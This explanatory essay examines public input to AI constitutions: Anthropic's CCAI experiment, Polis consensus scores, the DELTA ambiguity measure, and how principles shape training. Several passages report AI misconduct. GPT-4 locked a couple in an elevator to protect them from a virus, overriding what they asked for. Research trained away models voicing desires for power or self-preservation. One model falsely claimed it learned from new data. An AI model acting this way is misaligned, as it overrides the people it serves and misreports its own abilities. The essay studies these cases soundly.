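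His objection is different from the complaint about blandness. Every statement on a list could be specific and popular, and still nobody might support the whole list. Suppose seven rules each have 85 percent support. If the groups that don't support each rule overlap as little as possible, nobody supports all seven. If support for each rule were independent of support for the others, about 20 percent of people would support all of a list of ten such rules. Real opinions overlap more than this, but agreement on each of 75 principles is still much weaker than agreement on a constitution that contains them all. Huang and colleagues describe no vote on the finished list.

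Polis's developers are cautious about claiming consensus. Small and colleagues present GAC as a way to find "common ground and rough consensus" while respecting minority dissent. In notes on analyzing conversations, the Computational Democracy Project warns that even 90 percent agreement could hide an important minority view. Its guide to Polis also lists "the danger of engineering false consensus" among its subjects. GAC gives a small group more protection than a simple majority vote, which would let a group with 90 percent of the participants decide everything.

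That protection is a veto, however, so a small group can keep a statement off the list but can't add one without the other groups' support. The veto also makes it hard to select a rule that settles a conflict between the groups, since the group that would lose can usually block it. With CCAI's two seeds on liberty and the common good, for example, neither group imposed its view on the other, and the constitution has no guidance for the model on what to do when the two values conflict.

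The veto also works only for minorities that the software sorts into their own group. If blind participants make up 2 percent of each opinion group and all of them reject a rule that everyone else likes, its GAC will still be about 0.96. They would need to vote differently from other people on many statements to form their own group, and Polis allows at most five groups. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges in *Group Informed Consensus* that the score can vary significantly with the choice of groups. An organizer worried about a particular minority could ask participants whether they belong to it, with suitable privacy protections, and report its votes separately.

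## Testing whether wide agreement comes from vague wording

If vague wording lets people with opposing views agree, the statements supported in every opinion group should tend to be the ones readers interpret most differently. Testing this requires scoring each statement's ambiguity without using its votes.

### How DELTA measures ambiguity

Sally Dong, Luke Thorburn, Andrew Konya and Michiel Bakker proposed a score for ambiguity, DELTA (Divergence Evaluation of Linguistic Text Ambiguity), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. A panel of raters reads a rule and a set of cases, and judges whether the rule permits each case. DELTA rates a rule as more ambiguous when the raters disagree more.

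Each rater answers two questions about a case: does the rule permit it, and does the rule prohibit it? The rater's judgment counts as 1 if the rule permits the case and doesn't prohibit it, 0 if it prohibits the case and doesn't permit it, and 0.5 if the rater gives the same answer to both questions. If *x* is the average judgment across all raters, then

disagreement on a case = 4*x*(1 − *x*)

DELTA = the average disagreement over all cases

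Two verdicts drawn at random conflict with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*), which is at most one half, so doubling it gives a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose ten raters apply the rule "The AI should be fair" to two cases. In the first, a chatbot gives both sides equal space on climate change. Five say the rule permits this and five say it prohibits it, so *x* is 0.5 and the disagreement is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. In the second, a chatbot gives two identical essays different grades because of the students' names. Nine say the rule prohibits this and one says it permits it, so the disagreement is 4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36. The rule's DELTA score is the average, 0.68.

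The same rule would have looked much clearer with more cases like the essays, so scores are comparable only between rules that the same raters applied to the same cases.

A case can also score 1 when the raters agree. In an example from Dong and colleagues, a rule says students cannot use AI for their homework, and a student uses AI to quiz herself on the course. If every rater answered that the rule neither permits nor prohibits this, every judgment would be 0.5 and the disagreement score would be 1. Dong and colleagues count this as ambiguity because no reader can tell what the rule implies. An organizer writing an AI constitution might prefer to call the rule irrelevant to the case. The formula divides exactly into raters' own uncertainty and differences between raters, so an organizer could report the two separately.

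Scoring 72 statements with 60 cases and 30 raters takes about 260,000 answers, which would be slow and expensive to collect from people, so Dong and colleagues used language models. GPT-5 compared pairs of statements and generated cases that would comply with one and violate the other. It also generated descriptions of 30 people with a stake in the subject, in pairs with opposing interests. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then answered the questions as each of these people. The researchers chose a model that doesn't reason at length before answering because reasoning tends to make simulated raters more alike, so the amount of disagreement depends partly on which model simulates the raters.

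### How well the scores match human readers

To compare simulated raters with people, Dong and colleagues wrote 20 university policies on speech. One merely affirms the university's commitment to truth, while another prohibits only speech that is both meant to incite imminent lawless action and likely to succeed. They took 20 cases from real campus controversies, such as one about a professor who displayed a flag supporting the police on his office door. Thirty US adults, split evenly among Republicans, Independents and Democrats, judged each policy. The researchers asked them to apply the policy as a referee would and set aside their opinions of the speech.

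The rank correlation between the simulated and human scores was 0.48, which Dong and colleagues call moderate. A correlation of 1 would mean that both sets of scores put the policies in the same order, and 0 that the two orders were unrelated. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 20 policies. By a standard approximation, the underlying correlation could be anywhere from just above 0 to about 0.75.

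Simpler methods did worse. A score based on word concreteness ratings, from a dictionary of about 40,000 words, was only weakly related to the human results. Asking language models directly how ambiguous a policy was did only somewhat better, so a chatbot asked to flag vague statements this way would probably flag many of the wrong ones for an organizer.

A second test used rules whose wording gives a false impression of how people will apply them. Dong and colleagues modeled the test on Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. They created ten rules that sounded vague but that two camps would apply in the same way, and ten that sounded concrete but depended on terms the camps understood differently. To take invented examples, a rule that the head of state should be "one of us" sounds vague, but both camps might agree that it excludes the British monarch. A rule requiring a democratic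 mandate sounds more concrete, but one camp might insist on a popular election while the other would accept a vote in parliament.

DELTA ranked all ten vague-sounding rules as less ambiguous than the ten concrete-sounding ones, as intended. Language models that rated the rules directly ranked them in nearly the reverse order. Dong and colleagues designed the test to expose this weakness in direct ratings and set up the simulated raters to disagree about the contested terms. The test therefore confirms that DELTA finds disagreement when it is present, but gives little evidence of how often real readers disagree.

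### Ambiguity and support in four Polis conversations

Dong and colleagues then applied DELTA to four Polis conversations. One was the 2015 Taiwanese consultation on Uber. The other three came from Austria's Klimarat, a national citizens' assembly on climate policy that used Polis in 2022 to collect reactions from more than 5,000 people.

They defined a statement's support as its agreement rate in whichever of the two opinion groups agreed less. If 90 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other agreed, its support was 60 percent. For the main comparison, they kept only statements that at least 20 percent of each group had responded to, since a rate based on only a few votes is unreliable.

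| Conversation | Statements scored | Statements in the main comparison | Link between ambiguity and support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | 72 | 63 | Around zero |
| Production and consumption | 275 | 126 | Around zero |
| Housing | 314 | 91 | No stable link |
| Energy | 515 | 133 | Negative |

Dong and colleagues repeated the analysis with response thresholds from 0 to 90 percent and found no stable positive link between ambiguity and support across groups in any conversation. A positive link would be expected if vague wording won such support. In the energy conversation, more ambiguous statements had less support at every threshold. The rank correlation was statistically significant at thresholds from 10 to 40 percent, where it ranged from −0.14 to −0.30. Dong and colleagues treat this result as tentative because it appeared in only one of the four conversations. They suggest that people on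 both sides may want to know what a proposal would mean in practice, so an ambiguous one reassures neither.

How much these results count against the critics depends on how well the scores measure ambiguity. If the scores match human readers' judgments only as well as they did for campus speech, and their errors are unrelated to support, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.14. None of the four conversations had enough statements to distinguish that reliably from zero. A true correlation of 0.6 would appear as about 0.29, which should have been detectable in most of them. Vague statements may therefore still have a weak tendency to get more support, but a strong tendency is unlikely, at least in conversations like these.

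The comparison also leaves out passes, which lower a statement's GAC. The published vote counts include them, so a researcher could repeat the comparison with GAC itself.

### Agreement with statements from the Habermas Machine

Votes in Polis don't record how strongly people agree, so Dong and colleagues turned to the Habermas Machine, an AI system that reads the opinions of a small group and drafts statements the whole group might endorse. The system is meant to find common ground, which *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines as propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them deeply. Vague wording should be especially useful for finding common ground in this sense.

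The data came from a UK experiment in which groups of four or five people discussed questions such as whether to raise the minimum wage. Participants rated the system's statements on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Dong and colleagues kept the 203 rounds in which at least one person started out in favor and at least one opposed, which left 1,706 ratings.

The more ambiguous a statement was, the fewer people strongly agreed with it. The share who slightly agreed or were neutral grew by about as much, while the share who disagreed changed only a little.

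Each group had ranked these statements highest among the drafts it saw. Any draft that a group rejected as too vague isn't in the data, so the comparison may understate how much people dislike vagueness.

Polis would not record much of this loss of enthusiasm, because someone who moves from "strongly agree" to "slightly agree" would presumably still click "agree", leaving the statement's GAC unchanged. A bridging filter therefore doesn't penalize lukewarm compromises, even if it may not reward vague statements.

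### What the results leave open

The results are evidence against the claim that statements generally pass a bridging filter because they are vague. However, they come from exercises on taxis, climate policy and British politics, and nobody has published the same test for an AI constitution. CCAI's pool contained few practical proposals that could have beaten the vague statements, whereas people in Taiwan and Austria could choose between the two kinds. CCAI's statements and votes are public, so a researcher could run DELTA on its 275 statements, using chatbot answers as the cases.

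Dong and colleagues checked the simulated raters against people only for campus speech. They also had GPT-5 translate the Polis statements from Chinese and German before scoring them, so the scores describe the English version, while participants voted on the original wording. Translation may remove ambiguity that voters saw when it requires choosing one meaning for an unclear phrase.

The test covered only statements that moderators had approved, which excluded roughly half of each data export, so it can't show whether moderators had already removed the vaguest submissions or the most precise ones. It is also correlational and doesn't account for other differences between statements, such as length or extreme language.

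A more basic limit is that DELTA doesn't detect truisms. CCAI's rule about asking for clarification would probably get a low ambiguity score and high support, even though it settles no dispute. If the energy conversation contained many such truisms, they would have helped produce the negative correlation between ambiguity and support. A finding that clear statements win more support is therefore encouraging only if those statements also help settle disputes.

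People can also agree on a clear principle and then refuse to apply it, as many voters did in Prothro and Grigg's interviews. Nearly everyone agreed that people should have an equal chance to influence policy, yet more than three quarters of the highly educated voters in each town wanted only taxpayers to vote on tax-funded projects. Ambiguity can't explain such a plain conflict. DELTA might not reveal this problem, because its raters say what a rule permits, not whether they would accept the result.

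A judge therefore needs other checks to tell whether a statement is empty. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that having people rate each principle carefully is enough. Participants who rated 20 principles from two constitutions one at a time showed no significant preference for either constitution's principles. Factuality came tenth of the 20, although it had been an important consideration when people chose between the whole constitutions. People may need something to compare a principle with before they can tell how much it matters.

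### Looking for someone who would defend the opposite

One check is to write down the opposite of a statement and ask whether anyone would defend it. Two principles in CCAI's constitution favor the response that is "most acceptable" and the one that has "the most good qualities". Probably nobody would defend the opposite of either. But many parents and employers would defend the opposite of another principle, which favors the response most likely to go along with the user's questions "without filter".

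The judge has to look for a realistic opposite, which often takes more than inserting "not". For the statement that a chatbot should be as helpful to the user as possible, a realistic opposite is that it should refuse some requests to protect others, such as help with stalking someone. Many people would agree with that, while hardly anyone would agree that a chatbot should be unhelpful. Writing out the realistic alternative exposes a conflict that the original statement hid, and an organizer could then put both versions to a vote.

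Organizers can also build the check into the voting. In a study described on its alignment blog, OpenAI had participants rate criteria for a chatbot's response from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant the response should meet the criterion, a negative one meant it should avoid doing so, and a number further from zero meant the participant cared more. If almost all the ratings for a criterion are positive, few people in that sample would defend the opposite. A "disagree" vote in Polis is harder to interpret, because the participant could want the AI to do the opposite or only think the rule is unnecessary.

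A statement can fail this check and still be worth including. Almost nobody would argue that a chatbot should show users how to harm themselves, but a badly trained model might do it anyway. A rule against it could therefore change a model's behavior, even though the public didn't need a vote to settle the question.

### Trying the statement on two real answers

A judge can test whether a statement is too vague by taking two answers to the same prompt and deciding which one it favors. Huang and colleagues published several suitable pairs from the models they trained on the public's constitution and on Anthropic's. When they asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model declined, while the other began a story about a girl home alone at night. The public's constitution includes a principle preferring the "least scary" response, which clearly favors the refusal. The principle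 about jealousy towards humans favors neither answer.

Here is how a reader might apply some of the public's other principles to the published pairs.

| Prompt | The two answers | A principle that separates them | A principle that hardly does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the moon landing faked? | One explained the evidence that it was real; the other declined to take a view | Adhere to facts rather than opinion | Be least threatening or aggressive |
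| Should we ban dogfights to the death? | One said yes and called them cruel; the other declined to give advice | Best assist users with questions | Least endorse torture, slavery or cruelty |

The dogfighting answers differ greatly, but neither endorses cruelty. A principle on a serious subject can therefore be nearly useless for choosing between answers that trained models actually give. Huang and colleagues wrote some of their prompts to bring out differences between the two models, so answers to ordinary prompts would probably be harder to tell apart.

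A principle can pass the check without being good. The user had asked for a scary story, but people who voted for a less scary AI may have been thinking of threats or robots, and might have worded the statement differently if they had seen this pair.

An organizer should test each statement on many pairs, because one isn't enough to judge it by. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, define a principle's coverage as the share of pairs on which it favors one answer over the other. If a rule about users who claim to be in training mode does so for 3 pairs out of 200, its coverage is 1.5 percent. They studied principles that language models had inferred from people's choices between answers. The basic method often produced principles with almost no coverage, or broad ones that left the decision to whoever applied them.

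Coverage alone doesn't show whether a principle is useful. A principle about respect can have high coverage because a grader can nearly always pick one answer as more respectful, but another grader might pick the other. A rule about self-harm seldom applies to requests for recipes, but that is no reason to drop it. An organizer could measure coverage once on ordinary prompts and again on prompts where the rule is supposed to matter. If the rule has no coverage even on the second set, it is probably empty.

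The answers should also be hard to choose between. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a way to find such cases. The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between values and compared how twelve models responded. They found that developers' written specifications sometimes lacked the detail to distinguish better responses from worse ones. Organizers could test public statements on the prompts where models disagree most, since a clear rule would help in those cases.

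### Comparing the list with the developer's draft

A statement that passes both checks may still change nothing, because the developer already had the same rule. Anthropic's constitution and the public's both contain the sentence "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive." The public's version came from a seed statement that the CCAI team had taken from Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues found roughly 50 percent overlap in concepts between the two constitutions.

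The principle that a chatbot should identify itself as an AI shows why this check is needed. Companies that sell artificial companions might defend the opposite, and the principle would distinguish an honest answer from a deceptive one. But it adds little to the instructions, because Anthropic's constitution already had a rule favoring the response that most accurately represents the chatbot as an AI system and "not a human or other entity". Public support does give the developer a better justification for keeping that rule.

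A judge has to compare what the rules require as well as their subjects. Both constitutions cover privacy, for example, but Anthropic's favors the response with the least "personal, private, or confidential information belonging to others", while the public's favors the one that "least invades privacy". Anthropic's wording specifies what a grader should look for. The public's is broader and could also cover a chatbot that asks intrusive questions, but a grader would have to infer that.

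OpenAI used a similar comparison when it collected public input on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Participants ranked four possible responses to each prompt without reviewing the document. OpenAI then sorted the resulting proposals into clarifications, where people wanted behavior that fit the existing principles but the wording had left room for interpretation, and changes of principle, where people wanted something the document didn't support. If an organizer reported the number of each, outsiders could see how much the public had asked the developer to change. A clarification can still matter, especially if it settles what a model should do in cases the old wording left open.

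The comparison should also cover principles found only in Anthropic's constitution, because a public list can change a model by leaving something out. That constitution favors responses that don't offer medical advice. The public constitution has no close match, and none of its 75 principles mentions medicine, so a model trained on it might respond more freely to a user who describes symptoms.

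## Turning selected statements into principles and training a model

To turn the statements that met CCAI's cut-off into rules that a grader could use, the team split them into separate ideas, merged those that overlapped, and reworded the results. Participants had voted only on the earlier wording, so anything these steps removed or added was the team's choice.

### Splitting and merging

Splitting a statement usually kept its content. One participant wanted the AI to stay objective and to encourage users to look at other sources, and each request went into a different principle. Another asked the AI to "show concern for all but not try to inject its opinion" and to stick with facts. The resulting principle is about preferring facts to opinion and leaves out the concern for all.

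Huang and colleagues merged similar statements so that an idea wouldn't gain influence just because several people had submitted it. Three people worked out the mergers independently and then resolved their disagreements. In the published table, about 70 statements were merged into 34 principles. The other 41 principles appear to come from one statement each.

The number of principles on a subject affects how often training uses that subject to compare responses. The grader compares each pair of responses under one principle drawn at random, as He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) explain in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. The 13 statements on honesty and reliability became eight principles. If every principle was equally likely to be drawn, those eight decided about 11 percent of the comparisons, and the principle favoring the "most acceptable" response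 was used as often as the one about users who claim to be in training mode.

These mergers show what the team kept and what it lost.

| What participants wrote | Resulting principle favors the response that | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Discourage self-harm; don't show others how to harm themselves | "most discourages" self-harm, with a ban on showing users how | Keeps both ideas |
| Be adaptable, accessible and flexible to people with disabilities; be understanding of them | is most "understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible" to them | Keeps every quality |
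| Show all sides of a question or political disagreement; reflect both sides of the political spectrum; present all sides of a situation | gives balanced information on "all sides of a situation" | Drops the references to politics |
| Encourage users to look to other sources; perhaps present a warning to do outside research | "most encourages the user to look to other sources" | Drops the warning |

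The third merger changed the most. A rule about reflecting both sides of the political spectrum would apply to a question about taxes, but not obviously to one about whether the moon landing was faked. The merged rule applies to both. One participant had already asked for all sides of any situation, and the team merged the narrower statements into that broader version.

Merging statements can also create a conflict within a single principle. Three statements about kindness became a preference for the response that is "most kind, honest, objective, and helpful". If a user shares a bad poem and asks whether it is good, the kindest answer may not be the most honest, and the grader has to decide which quality matters more.

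Readers can check nearly all of this because the team published the table. The original statements are missing only from the row on accepting different kinds of people, which instead repeats two statements about asking for clarification, apparently by mistake.

### From "The AI should" to "Choose the response that"

Rewording the statements as principles turned requirements into comparisons between responses. Participants wrote that AI should never control humans, and the resulting principle was to choose the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans". One seed statement was that the AI should never provide information unless it was very confident. In the constitution, this became a preference for the response least likely to provide information without that confidence.

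Some change of this kind was unavoidable because the grader has to choose between two responses even when both break the rule. Repeatedly favoring the less dishonest answer should still make a model more honest, but a comparison can't set an absolute limit. The team partly preserved such limits in two principles, on self-harm and unlawful acts, by adding an instruction that begins "Do NOT choose responses".

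Other details disappeared for no such reason. One participant wanted the AI to identify itself as an AI "immediately", and the merged statement kept that word. The final principle dropped it and favors the response that "most identifies" itself as coming from an AI. A chatbot that reveals this only after an hour of conversation would break the participant's rule, but the principle would give a grader comparing two late replies no reason to penalize the delay.

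Rewording could also change what a statement was about. Participants who asked for AI to be accessible to people with disabilities may have wanted an app that works with a screen reader. A grader compares only two pieces of text, so it can reward a clear answer but not screen reader support.

One principle favors the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement", and presumably began as a request for AI to learn from its mistakes. Training a model on choices between two answers can't give it that ability, but can reward it for claiming to have it. When the team asked the public's model whether it could learn new things, it answered "Absolutely!" and said it became smarter as it saw more data. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution replied, more accurately, that its knowledge came from its initial training and didn't change with new experiences.

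Occasionally, rewording made a rule more precise. The statement that the AI should never sexually harass users became a preference for the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users". The new version makes users' views the standard, although participants hadn't voted on that.

### Generalities in both constitutions

The public's constitution contains some nearly empty principles, but so does Anthropic's.

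| Constitution | General principles | More specific principles |
|---|---|---|
| The public's | "has the most good qualities"; "most acceptable"; "most worthwhile" | Not "easily led astray" by tricks such as claiming training mode; asks for clarification when a question is unclear |
| Anthropic's | "more ethical and moral"; "less harmful and more acceptable behavior"; "most helpful, honest, and harmless" | Doesn't imply that the chatbot has a body; doesn't seem to offer financial advice, though general questions about investment are fine |

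He and colleagues cite "most worthwhile" and "most acceptable" as phrases that give no clear guidance. In Anthropic's list, 15 consecutive principles, about a quarter of the total, are slightly different wordings of a request for a harmless, ethical or polite response. No bridging filter selected them, and the people who wrote them knew far more about chatbots than most CCAI participants did. People who write rules for a chatbot evidently produce generalities even when they don't need the public's agreement.

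Anthropic may have had a technical reason for some of the repetition. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier finding that training works more reliably when the grader uses several principles instead of the same one every time. Repetition also gives an idea more weight. Huang and colleagues note that the word "harmless" appears six times in Anthropic's constitution.

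Some of the specific principles in Anthropic's list limit how far to take a value, which the public's principles mostly don't do. One principle is to choose the less harmful response but avoid answers that are "too preachy, obnoxious or overly-reactive". The list's rules on medical, legal and financial advice all allow general questions.

Huang and colleagues estimated that the two constitutions overlap by roughly 50 percent in concepts. They labeled each principle with a one- or two-word summary, such as "objectivity", looked for matches, and discussed borderline cases. For example, they decided that the public's rule on sexual harassment narrowly matched a broader Anthropic rule against insulting, harassing or hateful responses. Short labels hide differences in detail, so the estimate shows how far the two lists cover the same subjects, not how often they would favor the same response.

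### How the trained models differed

The team trained the two models in 2023 with the same data, settings and number of training steps, then compared them on standard tests. For helpfulness and harmlessness, paid raters talked to two models at once and chose the better response, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. The team converted these choices into scores using Elo, a rating system also used in chess, and set an existing Anthropic model's score at 0.

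| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The knowledge and math scores were nearly equal, as one would expect, because neither constitution teaches facts or arithmetic. The similar helpfulness scores are also little evidence about the constitutions, because both models learned helpfulness largely from the same human judgments. The constitutions guided the part of training meant to make the models harmless.

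The difference in harmlessness was 22 Elo points, which was only just statistically significant. It means that raters would prefer the model trained on Anthropic's constitution about 53 percent of the time. The published table labels this row "Harmfulness", which would reverse the result, but the text describes it as harmlessness. Anthropic's many principles about harm may explain the gap, though nobody has tested this.

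The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a test called BBQ, including age, religion and disability. The test gives a model too little information to answer a question and checks whether it relies on a stereotype. A question might describe a young man and an old man who both tried to use an app, then ask which of them struggled. The unbiased answer is that there is no way to know.

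On another test, which compares a model's answers with American opinion polls, the model trained on the public's rules was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model refusing more often to give opinions, whereas poll respondents seldom refuse. The result doesn't mean the training failed, because the participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, not one that shared their views.

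The same caution may have helped on the bias test. A model that readily declines to judge will more often answer "can't tell" when asked which man struggled with the app. The principle on disability may help explain the drop in disability bias, but bias also fell on dimensions that the public's constitution doesn't mention. For example, the public's model was less biased on nationality, even though the public's constitution doesn't mention it and Anthropic's explicitly opposes discrimination based on national origin.

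### Whether a model follows its principles

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests shows whether the model follows a particular principle. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing and evaluating constitutions, noted that researchers had not yet investigated this for models trained with Constitutional AI.

The public's model declined to tell a scary story and the other model told one, which is some of the best evidence that the public's constitution affected the model's behavior. Even a preference as short as "least scary", which few people would have thought to put in a constitution, seems to have changed the chatbot's response. But the public's constitution also has rules about violence and mental health, and the model mentioned "graphic depictions of death or violence" in its refusal, so any of these principles could have contributed.

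The team also asked the models whether they agreed with certain principles, including the rule against giving information without high confidence in its validity. The answer from the public's model began with the view that accuracy should be a high priority, which Huang and colleagues count as agreement. But the same answer added that withholding or qualifying information because of lower confidence "could limit transparency and meaningful exchange", which is close to an argument against the rule. A model's stated view of a principle is therefore weak evidence of how it behaves.

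A better test would be to train another model on the same constitution without one principle and compare the two models' answers to prompts where that principle should matter. If the model trained without "least scary" told the story, the principle probably caused the first model's refusal. Training 75 extra models would be expensive, but researchers could start with a few principles or remove related ones together.

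The test would work poorly for the emptiest principles. If removing the "most acceptable" principle changed the model's answers, nobody could say whether the original model had been following it, because people wouldn't agree on which answers were more acceptable.

### Whether a general principle is enough

Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well a single idea could guide an AI system's behavior. They first wrote principles to discourage five kinds of answers that might be warning signs, such as those expressing a desire for power or self-preservation. They then wrote nine principles that all expressed roughly the same idea, to "do what's best for humanity". Under one of these, the better response was the one that someone "who deeply loves humanity" would prefer.

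They used each set to train preference models and checked whether the models scored safe answers above risky ones. One question was whether the AI would say it ought to shape the political and economic world to serve its own goals, and the safe answer was no.

The general principle worked nearly as well as the targeted ones for several of the traits. It did worst on answers that insisted the AI had its own identity, where it favored the safe answer only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It also appeared to work only in the largest model tested, which had 175 billion parameters. Human raters judged a chatbot trained with the general principle almost as harmless as one trained on a more detailed constitution. Kundu and colleagues concluded that both kinds of principle are useful, because specific ones still gave better control over particular harms.

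This is good evidence that a platitude can train a model. One of the public's principles favors the response that "most contributes to the good of humans", which is hardly more specific than what Kundu and colleagues used. Such a principle doesn't settle any public dispute, but it can steer a chatbot away from answers that almost everyone would dislike.

The general idea relied on the prompts and on the grader's own understanding, though. Kundu and colleagues used nearly 98,000 prompts that a model had written to bring out troubling traits, so the grader often had to choose between a response that expressed such a trait and one that didn't. The grader also had to supply its own understanding of what is good for humanity. In a passage quoted in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Kundu and colleagues call this "a potentially huge problem" because the grader's interpretation will be culture-bound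 and presumably depends on its training text.

How serious that is depends on the purpose of the training. A developer who mainly wants a harmless chatbot may be satisfied with the grader's interpretation. But CCAI was meant to give the public more influence over a model's values. Two groups could both ask for the good of humanity and mean quite different things, yet the same training would give them the same model.

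### When graders read a principle differently

General principles are a problem partly because graders can understand them differently. He et al. tested this by asking five AI models whether chatbot responses in real user conversations complied with each of 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

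One dissenting model was enough to count as disagreement, so the models may often have split four to one. But they disagreed on the rule that a response must indicate "a desire solely for humanity's benefit" in more than 85 percent of conversations. Kundu and colleagues had included almost the same idea among their nine principles, and it helped train a well-behaved model.

The difference may come from the conversations. Kundu and colleagues used prompts about subjects such as power and survival, where the answer that puts humanity first is fairly clear, while He and colleagues used ordinary requests. If a user wants a soup recipe, one judge might say that the recipe complies because it shows no selfish desire, and another that it fails because it shows no desire at all. Comparing two responses, as the grader does in training, might also produce less disagreement than judging one response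 alone.

Clifford and colleagues used pairs of responses in their study of principles inferred from people's choices. When two different AI models both thought that a principle applied, they picked the same response about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. A single model gave the same answer 81 percent of the time when asked the same question again, so much of the disagreement was inconsistency within each model. The rest came from models interpreting the principles differently, and rewriting the principles to be clearer did not significantly reduce this part of the disagreement.

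The choice of grader can therefore affect what a public constitution does to a model. He and colleagues found that they could reduce disagreement by telling the judges how to interpret the rules, such as narrowly or broadly. Their study later appeared in PNAS. Ho, Nyarko and colleagues (2026) introduced it there, along with other papers on law and AI, in *At the boundary*, and asked how people can refine rules without settling for mere consistency. Even if five graders all agreed that fairness means giving the moon-landing hoax equal space, the participants who asked for a fair chatbot might object.

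### Trade-offs between principles

The principles would still conflict even if every grader understood each one the same way. The request for a scary story led to such a conflict, because the public's constitution favors both the most helpful response and the least scary one, and has no rule about which matters more.

Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model, but say that these decisions need much more human input. Drawing one principle at random for each comparison turns a conflict into something like a vote among the principles. Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbor's house, the grader must choose between instructions and a refusal, and 12 of the 75 principles clearly favor the refusal, 6 clearly favor the instructions, and 57 favor neither.

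If the grader picked at random under those 57 principles, it would choose the refusal in about 54 percent of comparisons of this kind. But graders have biases. A grader that chose the refusal 70 percent of the time when the principle gave no guidance would choose it in about 69 percent of all the comparisons, while one that chose it 30 percent of the time in those cases would choose it in only 39 percent. The same public constitution would therefore train the model toward refusing in the first case and toward helping in the second.

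The numbers are invented, and the separate training for helpfulness would also affect the result, but the example shows how empty principles can do harm. Each one adds a chance that the grader's own preferences will decide the judgment. Merging also matters more than it seems to, because combining two principles against crime into one would leave one fewer principle favoring the refusal. Even a "Do NOT" instruction has an effect only when its principle is drawn.

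Showing the grader the whole list at once would let it weigh the principles against each other, but wouldn't determine how it weighed them. Clifford and colleagues compared a model given a full list of principles with a majority vote among the same principles. The two chose the same response 73 percent of the time, which was also the rate they reported for agreement between models.

In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) found that a judge may also overlook violations when it reads many rules together. They gave six AI models a simplified, 57-rule version of OpenAI's Model Spec. In one conversation, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the chatbot suggested trying it for a few weeks. A judge found a violation when it saw only the rule on regulated advice, but found none when it saw all 57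 rules.

Liao and colleagues counted a judge as inconsistent when its verdict on the whole list didn't match its verdicts on the separate rules. This happened in roughly 10 to 30 percent of conversations with two rules and 40 to 80 percent with all 57. Part of the increase could come from false alarms. If a judge wrongly reported a violation 2 percent of the time on each rule, and its errors were independent, it would report at least one in about two-thirds of conversations across 57 separate checks. The verdict on the full list could then be the more sensible one. But the judges were also more lenient toward some rules that OpenAI treats as most important, including one on preventing imminent harm.

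Writing down priorities made judgments more consistent. Liao and colleagues had a model revise the rules to make them less ambiguous, and the two best versions both added rules about which other rules take precedence and when exceptions apply. With these versions, a judge went from inconsistent to consistent in about a fifth of the test conversations, and from consistent to inconsistent in 4 percent.

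Developers have moved the same way. *Living constitutions* (2026) compares the constitution that Anthropic now uses for Claude with the 2023 version and reports that the current one has a hierarchy of values. CCAI's votes can't supply such a ranking, because even high agreement with both honesty and kindness doesn't show which one people would give up when the two conflict. If the team had added a ranking after the vote, it would have made many of the most important choices itself.

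Ranking principles also leaves some conflicts unresolved. One of the public's principles comes from Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which says a robot may not injure a human being or allow one to come to harm through inaction. Asimov ranked this above obeying human orders. Researchers asked GPT-4 to follow his three laws while operating an elevator during an outbreak of a deadly virus. When a couple insisted on going to the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in for their own safety. It later released them, reasoning that keeping them there might do more harm than good. Asimov's ranking didn't settle whether the virus or the locked elevator was the greater danger.

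## Designs that ask participants for more than agreement

Votes on one statement at a time can't show whether people understand a rule in the same way, or which of two values they would give up when a chatbot can't serve both. Researchers have tried procedures in which participants answer harder questions. All of these take more effort than clicking "agree", and most address only one or two of the defects that make a statement an agreeable generality.

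### Writing rules by arguing over cases

Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested PolicyCraft, a website where a group writes rules together and tries them out on examples. The site is meant mainly to reduce ambiguity in the rules. A participant who thinks a rule is flawed or unclear attaches a case, a short description of something a person might do, and labels it as allowed, forbidden or left unclear by the rule as written. Participants vote separately on whether the case should be allowed, regardless of the current rule. If most people would forbid something that the rule allows, the site shows a yellow warning that suggests editing the rule. Anyone can edit it, as on Wikipedia, but must then check whether the new wording changes any labels.

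The labels and votes separate two kinds of disagreement that look the same in Polis. Suppose the rule is "The AI should be fair" and the case is a chatbot that gives claims that the moon landing was faked as much space as the evidence against them. If participants disagree on the label, the problem is the rule's wording. If they agree on the label but split on the vote, better wording won't help, because they want different things from the chatbot.

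Kuo and colleagues had students in two university classes spend three days writing rules for using generative AI in their courses. The researchers randomly assigned about half of each class to the full website and the rest to a version without the tools for cases. The students then voted on the finished rules. A rule had majority support if its upvotes exceeded its downvotes by more than half the number of participants.

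| | Class 1, no case tools | Class 1, case tools | Class 2, no case tools | Class 2, case tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
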